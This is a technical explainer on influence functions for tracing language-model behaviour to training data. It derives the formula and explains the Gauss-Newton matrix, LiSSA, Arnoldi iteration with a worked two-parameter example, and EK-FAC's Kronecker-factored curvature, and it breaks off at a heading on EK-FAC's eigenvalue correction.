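# EK-FAC and Arnoldi Influence Functions for Tracing Language Model Behaviour to Training Data

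## What influence functions compute and why the Hessian must be approximated

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model, a task called training data attribution. They come from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used them to find the observations that most affected a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A researcher picks a query, which is an input and the output to be explained, and the method scores every training example by its effect on that query.

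An influence score estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Measuring this directly means removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the results, which takes one training run per example. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, describes this as infeasible for large language models. Influence functions instead use calculus to estimate the effect from the finished model. The estimate requires the inverse of an enormous matrix, and the two leading ways to approximate this inverse are Arnoldi iteration and EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

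### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's $p$ parameters, $z_1,\dots,z_N$ for the training examples and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the minimum move:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

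Setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ removes $z$ from the data, and $\epsilon=+1/N$ adds a second copy. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, remembering that $\theta^*$ itself depends on $\epsilon$:

$$\big[\nabla^2R+\epsilon\nabla^2L\big]\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

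At $\epsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket disappears. What remains of the bracket is the Hessian $H=\nabla^2R(\theta^*)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and so

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

This gives the movement of the parameters. To get the effect on a query $q$, whose loss is usually the negative log-probability of its output, apply the chain rule:

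$$\frac{dL(q,\theta^*(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang keep the minus, while Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, drop it. Scores from here on follow the second convention:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would lower the query's loss, making its output more likely. Removing $z$ would raise the query's loss by about $I(z,q)/N$.

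To see how accurate the formula is in a simple case, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to $N$ measurements by squared error, with loss $L=\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ on each measurement $z$. The minimiser $\theta^*$ is the mean, $H$ equals 1, and the formula predicts that deleting $z$ shifts the mean by $(\theta^*-z)/N$. The true shift is $(\theta^*-z)/(N-1)$, so with a hundred measurements the estimate is one per cent too small.

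### What the inverse Hessian adds

The dot product of the two gradients measures whether a small step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the other examples' "resistance" to the removal of $z$. Removing $z$ moves the parameters little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them there. It can move them further in flat directions, where $z$ may have been the main constraint.

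The eigenvectors of $H$ make this exact. They are perpendicular directions $v_j$ in parameter space, each with a single number $\lambda_j$, its eigenvalue, for the curvature along it. In those terms

$$I(z,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\langle\nabla L(q),v_j\rangle\,\langle\nabla L(z),v_j\rangle}{\lambda_j},$$

so flat directions count for more than steep ones. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix removes the weights and leaves the gradient dot product, the simplest baseline in this literature. Koh and Liang showed what the replacement can lose, using a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the query's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful. With it, many images sharing the query's label turned out to be harmful.

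### Where neural networks break the derivation

The derivation relied on two assumptions that hold for a small regularised regression but not for a language model. The first is that $\theta^*$ is a minimum. Developers stop training early, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero at the final parameters $\theta^s$. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that retraining from $\theta^s$ without $z$ mostly shows the effect of training for longer, which obscures the effect of removing $z$.

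The derivation also requires $H$ to be invertible, and the loss curves upward in every direction only if all of $H$'s eigenvalues are positive. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many directions in which the loss barely changes. The eigenvalues for these directions are near zero, so dividing by them magnifies any error in the gradients. A negative eigenvalue is worse, because the loss curves downward in that direction and the formula contributes a term with the wrong sign.

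The usual first remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\delta I$ and so adds a small constant $\delta$ to every eigenvalue. Most papers write $\lambda$ for this constant, but here $\lambda$ always means an eigenvalue. Koh and Liang used $\delta=0.01$ on a small convolutional network. Damping makes the Hessian positive definite only if $\delta$ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. A smaller $\delta$ can even do harm, because an eigenvalue close to $-\delta$ becomes nearly zero and the inverse divides by it. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found an eigenvalue of about −5 in an image-recognition network whose regularisation was of the order of 0.0001.

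The severity of the problem in large language models depends on the data used to measure it. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. The influence formula calls for the Hessian of the training loss, but the model's training data are not public, so the paper used Wikipedia text instead. *HessFormer* (2025) suggests that this difference matters. For Pythia, a family of models with a public training corpus, the negative eigenvalues vanished on a large enough sample of the training data but persisted on other text.

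Convexity is less essential than the textbook derivation implies. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues proved in 2023 that, wherever $H$ is invertible, the same formula describes a nearby point at which the reweighted loss has the same gradient as before, although retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the question it answers

Most current work on language models avoids negative eigenvalues by changing the matrix. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's outputs on example $i$, which for a language model are the scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, and $C_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

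$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top C_iJ_i}_{G}\;+\;\frac1N\sum_i\sum_c\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_{ic}}\nabla^2y_{ic}.$$

The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The second contains the network's curvature, and dropping it means treating the outputs as linear in the parameters. Cross-entropy, the standard language-modelling loss, is convex in the outputs, so neither $C_i$ nor $G$ has negative eigenvalues. $G+\delta I$ is therefore invertible for any damping $\delta > 0$.

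This looks like one more approximation, but it is also the exact answer to a different question. Bae and colleagues defined that question as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the change in a model fine-tuned on one extra example while held close to its current outputs and weights:

$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_iD_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

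Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, the loss at the new outputs minus its straight-line extrapolation from the old ones:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For cross-entropy, keeping $D_i$ small is the same as training on the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the true next tokens. The divergence is never negative and equals zero at the current outputs. At $\epsilon=0$, then, the current parameters are already optimal, wherever training stopped. Its slope with respect to the outputs is also zero there, which removes the network-curvature term from the second derivative and leaves exactly $G$. Repeating the implicit differentiation gives

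$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

*Steering by Influence* (2026) also concludes that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF. In the PBRF, damping is the strength of the penalty on moving the weights.

The PBRF can differ a great deal from a retrained model. Bae and colleagues split the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts, measured by how far the networks' outputs moved on the training data. For a two-layer transformer, the largest parts came from stopping before convergence (61.7) and from starting at the finished weights instead of from scratch (57.9), followed by the damping penalty (30.8). Treating the response as linear added 5.0, and solving the linear system inexactly added 3.3. A better approximation to the inverse can shrink only the last part. However, the network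 was tiny and the solver was a slow iterative one, so the 3.3 doesn't show how much error EK-FAC or Arnoldi would add.

Damping also controls how much the method differs from the gradient dot product. Up to a constant factor, the damped inverse scales the gradient's component along a direction of curvature $\lambda_j$ by $\delta/(\lambda_j+\delta)$. With $\delta=5$, this factor is 0.6 per cent for a curvature of 780 and 99 per cent for a curvature of 0.05. As $\delta$ grows, all the factors approach 1 and the ranking of examples becomes that of the gradient dot product.

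Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, compared the normalised gradient dot product with normalised influence on ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Unrelated sentences generally scored as more similar under the dot product, so influence distinguished the paraphrases more clearly. They suggest that the steep directions carry general features such as sentence structure, and the flat ones more specific content. The inverse Hessian does give flat directions more weight than steep ones, but twenty sentences are weak evidence for this interpretation of what the directions carry.

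### Solving for one vector at a time

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, and $G$ is the same size. Storing either matrix at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes. According to Koh and Liang, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $Np^2+p^3$ operations, and $p^3$ alone is $10^{27}$ for this model.

Automatic differentiation can, however, compute the product $Hv$ without forming the Hessian $H$. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. For one training example, it takes about as much compute as a gradient. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) also uses Hessian-vector products to study the eigenvalues of Hessians too large to store.

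An influence score requires an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which iterative solvers compute from many ordinary Hessian-vector products. Because the matrix is symmetric, the solver can start from the query's gradient and compute $s=(G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla L(q)$ once per query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of $s$ and that example's gradient.

Conjugate gradient finds $s$ by minimising the quadratic $\frac12t^\top(G+\delta I)t-t^\top\nabla L(q)$ over $t$. It needs $p$ iterations for an exact answer and far fewer for a usable one, but each iteration passes over the whole training set, so the method is poorly suited to a large corpus.

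LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) gets by with small random batches. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it to train convex models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence. It extends the series $1/x=\sum_t(1-x)^t$ from numbers to matrices. Starting from $u_0=v$, each step computes

$$u_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\delta I)\big)u_{j-1},$$

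where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a fresh batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the sequence settles, $u_j$ and $u_{j-1}$ agree on average and the equation reduces to $\alpha u=(G+\delta I)^{-1}v$, so $\alpha u_j$ is the answer. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) includes a proof that these steps are ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic.

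Running $T$ steps on batches of $b$ examples takes on the order of $Tbp$ operations and memory proportional to $p$, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), and accurate results often need thousands of steps. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, limits the step size $\alpha$ to less than $1/(\lambda_{\max}+\delta)$, while each step removes only a fraction $\alpha\delta$ of the remaining error in the flattest directions. The number of steps therefore grows roughly as $\lambda_{\max}/\delta$.

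Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of $G$ at about 780 for OPT 1.3B, 1,600 for Llama-1 7B and 5,600 for Mistral 7B. With damping of 5, they recommended at least 500, 1,000 and 2,000 LiSSA steps for these models. Damping of 0.5 would require about ten times as many. Each step requires three forward passes and one backward pass, and they could run LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models using four A100 processors. It is therefore practical for a handful of queries, and they recommend it mainly as a check on methods that need less compute.

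### Two routes to a reusable inverse

Each new query needs its own solve from the beginning, because nothing carries over from the last one. Self-influence, an example's score on itself, takes even more computation because it requires a separate solve for every training example. EK-FAC and Arnoldi both do the heavy computation on the matrix once and store a form of it that is easy to invert.

Schioppa and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, approximate the full Hessian $H$ using a few of its eigenvectors. They run $n$ Arnoldi iterations, each using a Hessian-vector product, and keep the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Inverting the stored matrix then takes $k$ divisions. The method needs no assumption about the network's layer structure, but it ignores any part of a gradient outside the span of those $k$ eigenvectors.

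EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues brought to influence functions, keeps every direction in the layers it covers and simplifies the matrix instead. It treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's block of $G$ using two much smaller matrices. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses damped EK-FAC to approximate the inverse and interprets the resulting scores as approximations to the PBRF.

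## How Arnoldi influence estimation works

Schioppa and colleagues use a few hundred Hessian-vector products to find the directions in which the training loss curves most, then invert the Hessian $H$ along those directions only. They released the method in 2021 and published it at AAAI in 2022. The underlying numerical procedure is named after W. E. Arnoldi, who described it in 1951.

### Repeated multiplication by the Hessian

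The procedure starts from a random vector $r$ with one entry per parameter. Like any vector, $r$ is a combination of the eigenvectors of $H$, say $r=\sum_j c_jv_j$. Multiplying by $H$ scales each component by its eigenvalue, so after $m$ multiplications

$$H^mr=\sum_j c_j\lambda_j^m v_j.$$

The components whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values soon dominate. If one eigenvalue is 10 and another is 1, three multiplications increase the ratio between their components a thousandfold. A component with a negative eigenvalue changes sign at each step but grows just as fast as one with a positive eigenvalue of the same absolute value.

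The last vector in the sequence gives only the single most dominant direction. The earlier ones contain other mixtures of the leading eigenvectors, and together they hold enough information to separate several of them. All the combinations of these vectors form the Krylov subspace:

$$K_n=\operatorname{span}\{r,\,Hr,\,H^2r,\dots,H^{n-1}r\}.$$

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024), which applies Arnoldi iteration to the image generator Stable Diffusion, also says that large eigenvalues appear early because they dominate in this subspace.

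The raw vectors make a poor basis because the later ones point in almost the same direction. As each new vector is computed, Arnoldi iteration subtracts its components along all the earlier basis vectors and scales the remainder to length 1. This produces perpendicular unit vectors $w_0,\dots,w_{n-1}$, which form the columns of a matrix $W$ with $p$ rows.

The sizes of the subtracted components and the lengths of the remainders fill in a small $n\times n$ matrix, $A=W^\top HW$, which describes how $H$ acts within the subspace. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of $H$, usually most accurately for the largest ones. With $n=200$ the matrix has 40,000 entries, so ordinary software can find its eigenvalues almost at once.

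### Why a symmetric matrix reduces Arnoldi to Lanczos

By construction, $Hw_j$ is a combination of $w_0,\dots,w_{j+1}$, so the entries of $A$ more than one place below the diagonal are zero. The Hessian is symmetric, so $A$ is too, and its entries more than one place above the diagonal are also zero. This leaves only three diagonals, so each new vector only needs to be corrected against the two before it. This shorter procedure is Lanczos iteration, published in 1950. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) treats the names Arnoldi and Lanczos as equivalent when the matrix is symmetric, and *GradVis* (2019) uses the three-diagonal matrix to estimate the whole range of a network's curvatures.

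Schioppa and colleagues nevertheless correct each vector against all the earlier ones. The shortcut holds only in exact arithmetic and with the same $H$ at every step. In practice, rounding errors gradually stop the basis vectors from being perpendicular, and the method estimates $H$ from small batches of examples, so the estimate varies slightly between steps. $A$ is then not quite symmetric. DEEL's *Arnoldi Influence Calculator*, a separate implementation, has an option to make $A$ symmetric before computing its eigenvalues.

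### The algorithm in three parts

The published algorithm first builds the basis. It draws $r$ from a normal distribution and scales it to length 1 to get the first basis vector. Then, $n$ times, it multiplies the newest basis vector by $H$, records and subtracts the product's components along the basis vectors so far, records the length of the remainder, and divides the remainder by that length to get the next basis vector. The indices in the original pseudocode would overwrite the recorded lengths if followed literally, but *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* gives a version with the usual matrix indexing.

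The next step, distillation, drops the extra row of $A$ and the extra basis vector left over from the first part. It then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the remaining square matrix and keeps the $k$ pairs with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Each kept eigenvector $e_j$ contains the coefficients for combining the basis vectors into a direction in parameter space, $v_j=We_j$. The dropped row provides a check on accuracy with little extra computation. Multiplying its one non-zero entry by the last entry of $e_j$ gives, up to sign, the length of $Hv_j-\lambda_jv_j$, which would be zero for a true eigenvector. This check is exact when $H$ stays fixed throughout.

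The third part scores a training example $z$ against a query $q$. It takes the component of each gradient along the $k$ stored directions, divides by the eigenvalues and adds up the products:

$$I_k(z,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\langle\nabla L(q),v_j\rangle\,\langle\nabla L(z),v_j\rangle}{\lambda_j}.$$

This is the exact eigenvector formula for influence, cut off after $k$ terms. The first two parts run once per model, and only the third runs again for new examples and queries.

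If the eigenvalues are positive, the division can be split equally between the two gradients. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) divides each example's $j$-th component by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. Each example becomes a list of $k$ numbers, and the dot product of two examples' lists is their influence score. The paper uses these lists to group test examples that a model gets wrong for similar reasons.

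### A worked example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 10 and 1, with eigenvectors along the two axes, so the algorithm's answer is easy to check. Let the random starting vector be $w_0=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which already has length 1.

Multiplying by $H$ gives $Hw_0=(6,\,0.8)$, whose component along $w_0$ is $6\times0.6+0.8\times0.8=4.24$. Subtracting $4.24\,w_0$ leaves $(3.456,\,-2.592)$, a vector of length 4.32, and dividing by that length gives $w_1=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The second multiplication gives $Hw_1=(8,\,-0.6)$, with components 4.32 along $w_0$ and 6.76 along $w_1$. Nothing remains after subtracting both, because two vectors already span the plane. The small matrix is

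$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 10 and 1, as expected. The eigenvector for 10 is $e_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and combining the basis vectors with these weights gives $0.6\,w_0+0.8\,w_1=(1,\,0)$, the steep axis. The recovery is exact only because the number of iterations equals the number of parameters. After one iteration, $A$ would have been the number 4.24, a poor estimate of either eigenvalue.

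For a query gradient of $(2,\,1)$ and a training gradient of $(3,\,4)$, the full influence score is $2\times3/10+1\times4/1=4.6$. With $k=1$, the method keeps only the steep axis and returns 0.6.

The missing term is the larger one because the flat axis has the smaller eigenvalue. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes more generally that the largest eigenvalues of $H$ correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of $H^{-1}$, so the method keeps the directions that the inverse weights least. Schioppa and colleagues also tried Arnoldi iteration on $H^{-1}$, which would find the flat directions first, but each multiplication by $H^{-1}$ requires its own run of an iterative solver such as LiSSA. With 50 LiSSA steps per run, the procedure was 50 times slower, and they did not find it competitive.

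### Projecting gradients without storing them

Scoring requires only $k$ numbers from each gradient. Ordinary backpropagation (reverse-mode differentiation) would produce the whole gradient first. For a model with 300 million parameters, the gradient would take up 1.2 gigabytes per example at four bytes per number.

Forward-mode differentiation avoids this. Given a direction $v_j$, the program runs the computation from input to loss and tracks how fast each intermediate value would change if the parameters moved along $v_j$. The rate of change of the loss is $\langle\nabla L(z),v_j\rangle$, the component that the score requires. Repeating the pass for each of the $k$ directions gives all the components without ever forming the full gradient in memory. The program must store $v_j$, which is as large as the model, but one copy is enough for a whole batch, and each pass gives a separate component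 for every example in it.

This saving allows larger batches. On a translation model, Schioppa and colleagues scored 512 examples at a time with Arnoldi, but they had to reduce the batches to 64 for a baseline that used a random subset of the parameters, because it needed backpropagation. However, scoring time with forward mode grows with $k$. On a small image classifier, scoring took 0.2 seconds with ten directions and 1.9 seconds with a hundred.

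Hessian-vector products can also use forward mode. The AAAI version by Schioppa and colleagues specifies a forward-mode pass over a reverse-mode gradient. The attribution library dattri offers this combination and an alternative with two reverse passes, according to TRAIS Lab's documentation page *Random Projection*. The alternative takes more memory but works with more types of network operation.

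### Why random directions are not enough

Forward mode works for any set of directions, and using random ones would remove the need to build a basis. If the projection matrix has suitably scaled random normal entries, the dot product of two projected gradients equals, on average, the dot product of the full gradients. However, the gradient dot product ignores curvature.

Restricting $H$ to the random subspace and inverting the resulting small matrix can approximate the inverse Hessian poorly, because $H$ generally moves vectors out of such a subspace. In the worked example, suppose the subspace is the line through $w_0$. Multiplying $w_0$ by $H$ gives $4.24\,w_0+4.32\,w_1$, so more than half of the result's squared length lies off the line. The restricted matrix is the number 4.24, with inverse 0.24. The true inverse Hessian, measured along the same line, gives $0.36/10+0.64/1=0.68$, almost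 three times as much.

If a subspace is spanned by eigenvectors of $H$, multiplying by $H$ keeps every vector in the subspace, because $H$ only rescales each eigenvector. The Krylov subspace nearly has this property. $H$ maps $r$ to $Hr$, $Hr$ to $H^2r$, and so on, and each result is already in the subspace except possibly the one from the last vector. Schioppa and colleagues compared Arnoldi with random projection on a digit classifier with 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Random projection needed considerably more dimensions to recover the largest eigenvalues.

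### Settings and run times

For their main experiments, Schioppa and colleagues ran $n=200$ iterations, computed each Hessian-vector product on 512 training examples, and kept between 10 and 100 eigenvectors. In 2019, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao had used 90 Lanczos iterations, each on the full dataset, to study how curvature changes during training. Using smaller batches seems to make little difference. When Schioppa and colleagues repeated one experiment using the full dataset for every product, the results were almost identical, although the network had only 800,000 parameters.

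Two hundred iterations took 139 minutes for a standard translation Transformer, or about 42 seconds each. The largest model, a vision Transformer with 300 million parameters, took 15 hours on a single four-core TPUv2, a Google machine-learning processor. Run time grew linearly with model size across the networks timed. If that trend held, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about two weeks on the same hardware.

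The basis also did not fit in the processor's memory. Two hundred vectors of 300 million numbers occupy 240 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the result of each iteration was moved to the host computer's memory. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) addresses this kind of bottleneck by compressing gradients and Hessian-vector products.

Once the basis exists, scoring is fast. Schioppa and colleagues used ten eigenvectors and a 16-core TPUv2 to compute self-influence for 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour. At that rate, scoring the 100 million pairs in their largest dataset would take about 45 hours.

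The reported speed-up of three to four orders of magnitude over LiSSA compares only scoring times and leaves out the time needed to build the Arnoldi basis. On the network with 800,000 parameters, scoring took 4,900 seconds for LiSSA with ten steps per example and 0.2 seconds for Arnoldi with ten eigenvectors. Building the basis took another 353 seconds, so Arnoldi was about 14 times faster overall. The advantage grows with the number of examples, because LiSSA must solve a new system for each self-influence score.

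For a single query, Arnoldi may have no advantage over LiSSA, because 200 steps of LiSSA use as many Hessian-vector products as 200 Arnoldi iterations.

Later papers have used different settings. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* used 500 iterations and kept 100 directions. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) used 60 iterations and 30 eigenvectors for LongT5, a language model designed for long inputs. Increasing the number of eigenvectors to 100 hardly changed its self-influence rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.99 and about 94 per cent overlap in the highest-scoring tenth of examples. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but because both settings leave out the flat directions, it is weaker evidence that the rankings are correct.

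TRAIS Lab's library defaults to 100 iterations and keeps up to 100 directions. This retains every Ritz value, including the smaller ones, which the iteration is unlikely to have approximated well. Schioppa and colleagues kept fewer directions than iterations, which avoids most of these smaller values. Their code is available as Google Research's *Jax Influence*.

### Negative eigenvalues

The method selects eigenvalues by absolute value, so it can keep large negative ones, whose terms have the wrong sign. In self-influence, such a term implies that giving an example more weight in training would raise the model's loss on that example, which cannot happen at a true minimum with an invertible Hessian.

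Schioppa and colleagues handled this problem differently across experiments. They trained their smallest digit classifier with enough regularisation to make the Hessian positive definite. For the vision Transformer with 300 million parameters, they chose a version trained to favour a smoother loss surface and fine-tuned it to classify small images. It still ended at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Negative eigenvalues made up 7 per cent of the total magnitude of the top 100, and the researchers kept only the positive ones. This removes the terms with the wrong sign, but it also leaves some of the most strongly curved directions out of the scores.

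The main alternative is damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* found negative curvature in two fine-tuned language models, BART and DistilGPT-2, and used the smallest constant that stopped its iterative solver from diverging. TRAIS Lab's library can apply damping, with a constant $\delta$, inside each Hessian-vector product.

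In exact arithmetic, damping doesn't change the Arnoldi basis. Replacing $H$ with $H+\delta I$ turns $Hr$ into $Hr+\delta r$, which lies in the same Krylov subspace. The Ritz vectors also stay the same, and every Ritz value rises by $\delta$. A researcher who has saved all $n$ Ritz values and vectors can therefore try several damping values with almost no extra computation. However, the top $k$ by magnitude may change. With $\delta=5$, eigenvalues of −8 and 2 become −3 and 7, which reverses their order.

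When some eigenvalues are exactly zero, the undamped inverse does not exist. In their 2023 paper, Schioppa and colleagues handle this case by holding the parameters fixed along the zero-curvature directions and applying the influence formula to the rest. Arnoldi influence approximates this by letting the parameters move only along the $k$ directions it keeps. On this interpretation, its scores estimate how a model would respond to a reweighted example under that restriction.

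## How EK-FAC influence estimation works

EK-FAC began as a way to train networks faster. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, an optimiser that multiplies each training gradient by an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) corrected the eigenvalues of that approximation, producing EK-FAC. Influence functions also multiply a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, so Grosse and colleagues were able to use EK-FAC to estimate them in 2023. A finished model's weights are fixed, so one curvature estimate can be used for every query, whereas an optimiser has to keep re-estimating the curvature as the weights change.

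### Rewriting G as the Fisher matrix

The formula for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ uses $J_i$, the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. Computing $J_i$ by backpropagation takes one backward pass per output, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. The Fisher information matrix $F$ avoids this. To estimate it, run the model on a training input $x_i$, draw a label $c$ from the model's own predicted probabilities $\pi_i$, and compute the gradient of the loss on that label. The matrix is the average outer product of these gradients:

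$$F=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E_{c\sim\pi_i}\big[\nabla L(x_i,c)\,\nabla L(x_i,c)^\top\big].$$

For a model that turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function and trains with cross-entropy, $F$ equals $G$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $\pi_i-e_c$, where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging its outer product over the random label gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\pi_i-e_c)(\pi_i-e_c)^\top\big]=\operatorname{diag}(\pi_i)-\pi_i\pi_i^\top=C_i,$$

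which is the matrix of second derivatives in the formula for $G$. Multiplying by $J_i^\top$ on the left and $J_i$ on the right then gives each example's contribution to $G$.

The labels must be sampled from the model, because using the true labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. Sampled labels reproduce this value on average, because the rare wrong label has a large gradient. The correct label alone gives $0.01^2=0.0001$, which is about a hundred times too small. George and colleagues used the empirical Fisher in their training experiments, so code written for optimisation may not compute the matrix needed for influence functions.

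Grosse and colleagues call the gradients from sampled labels pseudo-gradients. Sampling adds noise, but Martens and Grosse found that one extra backward pass per batch gave a good enough estimate.

A language model draws a label at every position in the training text, but the input at the next position is still the true token. The loss must also be the sum over tokens, not the mean. Taking the mean over $T$ tokens divides the second derivatives by $T$ but the outer product of the gradients by $T^2$, so $F$ would be $T$ times smaller than $G$.

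### One block per layer

Each entry of $F$ belongs to a pair of weights and equals the average product of their pseudo-gradients. K-FAC sets the entry to zero if the two weights are in different layers. This leaves one block $G_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, so the matrix can be inverted one block at a time.

Martens and Grosse found that many of the entries between layers were large in a small digit classifier. In the inverse, however, the large entries were mostly in the blocks for single layers and for pairs of adjacent layers. They explain this by interpreting the inverse as a measure of how well each gradient component predicts another once all the rest are known. The gradients of other weights in the same layer usually predict a weight's gradient best, followed by those in adjacent layers. Martens and Grosse also built a more accurate version of K-FAC that keeps the links between adjacent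 layers, but EK-FAC influence uses the simpler version without them.

### Kronecker factors

A block is still far too large to store, so K-FAC shrinks it by using the form of a layer's gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector $a$ of $M$ inputs by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $P$ outputs. (The letters $W$ and $A$ no longer refer to the Arnoldi matrices.) Let $g$ be the pseudo-gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight from input $i$ to output $j$ has the gradient $a_ig_j$, so the gradient of the whole layer is the matrix $ga^\top$. A bias fits the same pattern if $a$ includes an extra entry fixed at 1.

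Stacking the columns of $ga^\top$ into one long vector gives $a\otimes g$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the object on its left with that entry times the whole object on its right. The block is the average outer product of this vector, and K-FAC splits the average in two:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S.$$

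The matrix $A$ has $M$ rows and describes which inputs tend to be active together. The matrix $S$ has $P$ rows and does the same for the output gradients. Both are averages over data, so their size does not depend on the number of examples.

The Kronecker product is useful because its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. To multiply a vector by $(A\otimes S)^{-1}$, reshape it into a $P\times M$ matrix $V$ and compute

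$$S^{-1}VA^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, inverting the two factors takes on the order of $4\times10^{12}$ operations. Inverting the full block would take about $3\times10^{23}$.

The split replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation and do not expect it to become exact under realistic conditions. It would be exact if inputs and output gradients followed a joint normal distribution. This result depends on drawing the labels from the model, which makes the pseudo-gradients average to zero for every input.

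According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), the split loses information in practice when some inputs are active mainly on examples that also produce large gradients. $A$ and $S$ don't capture this correlation because each is a separate average over all examples.

### What the eigenvalue correction repairs

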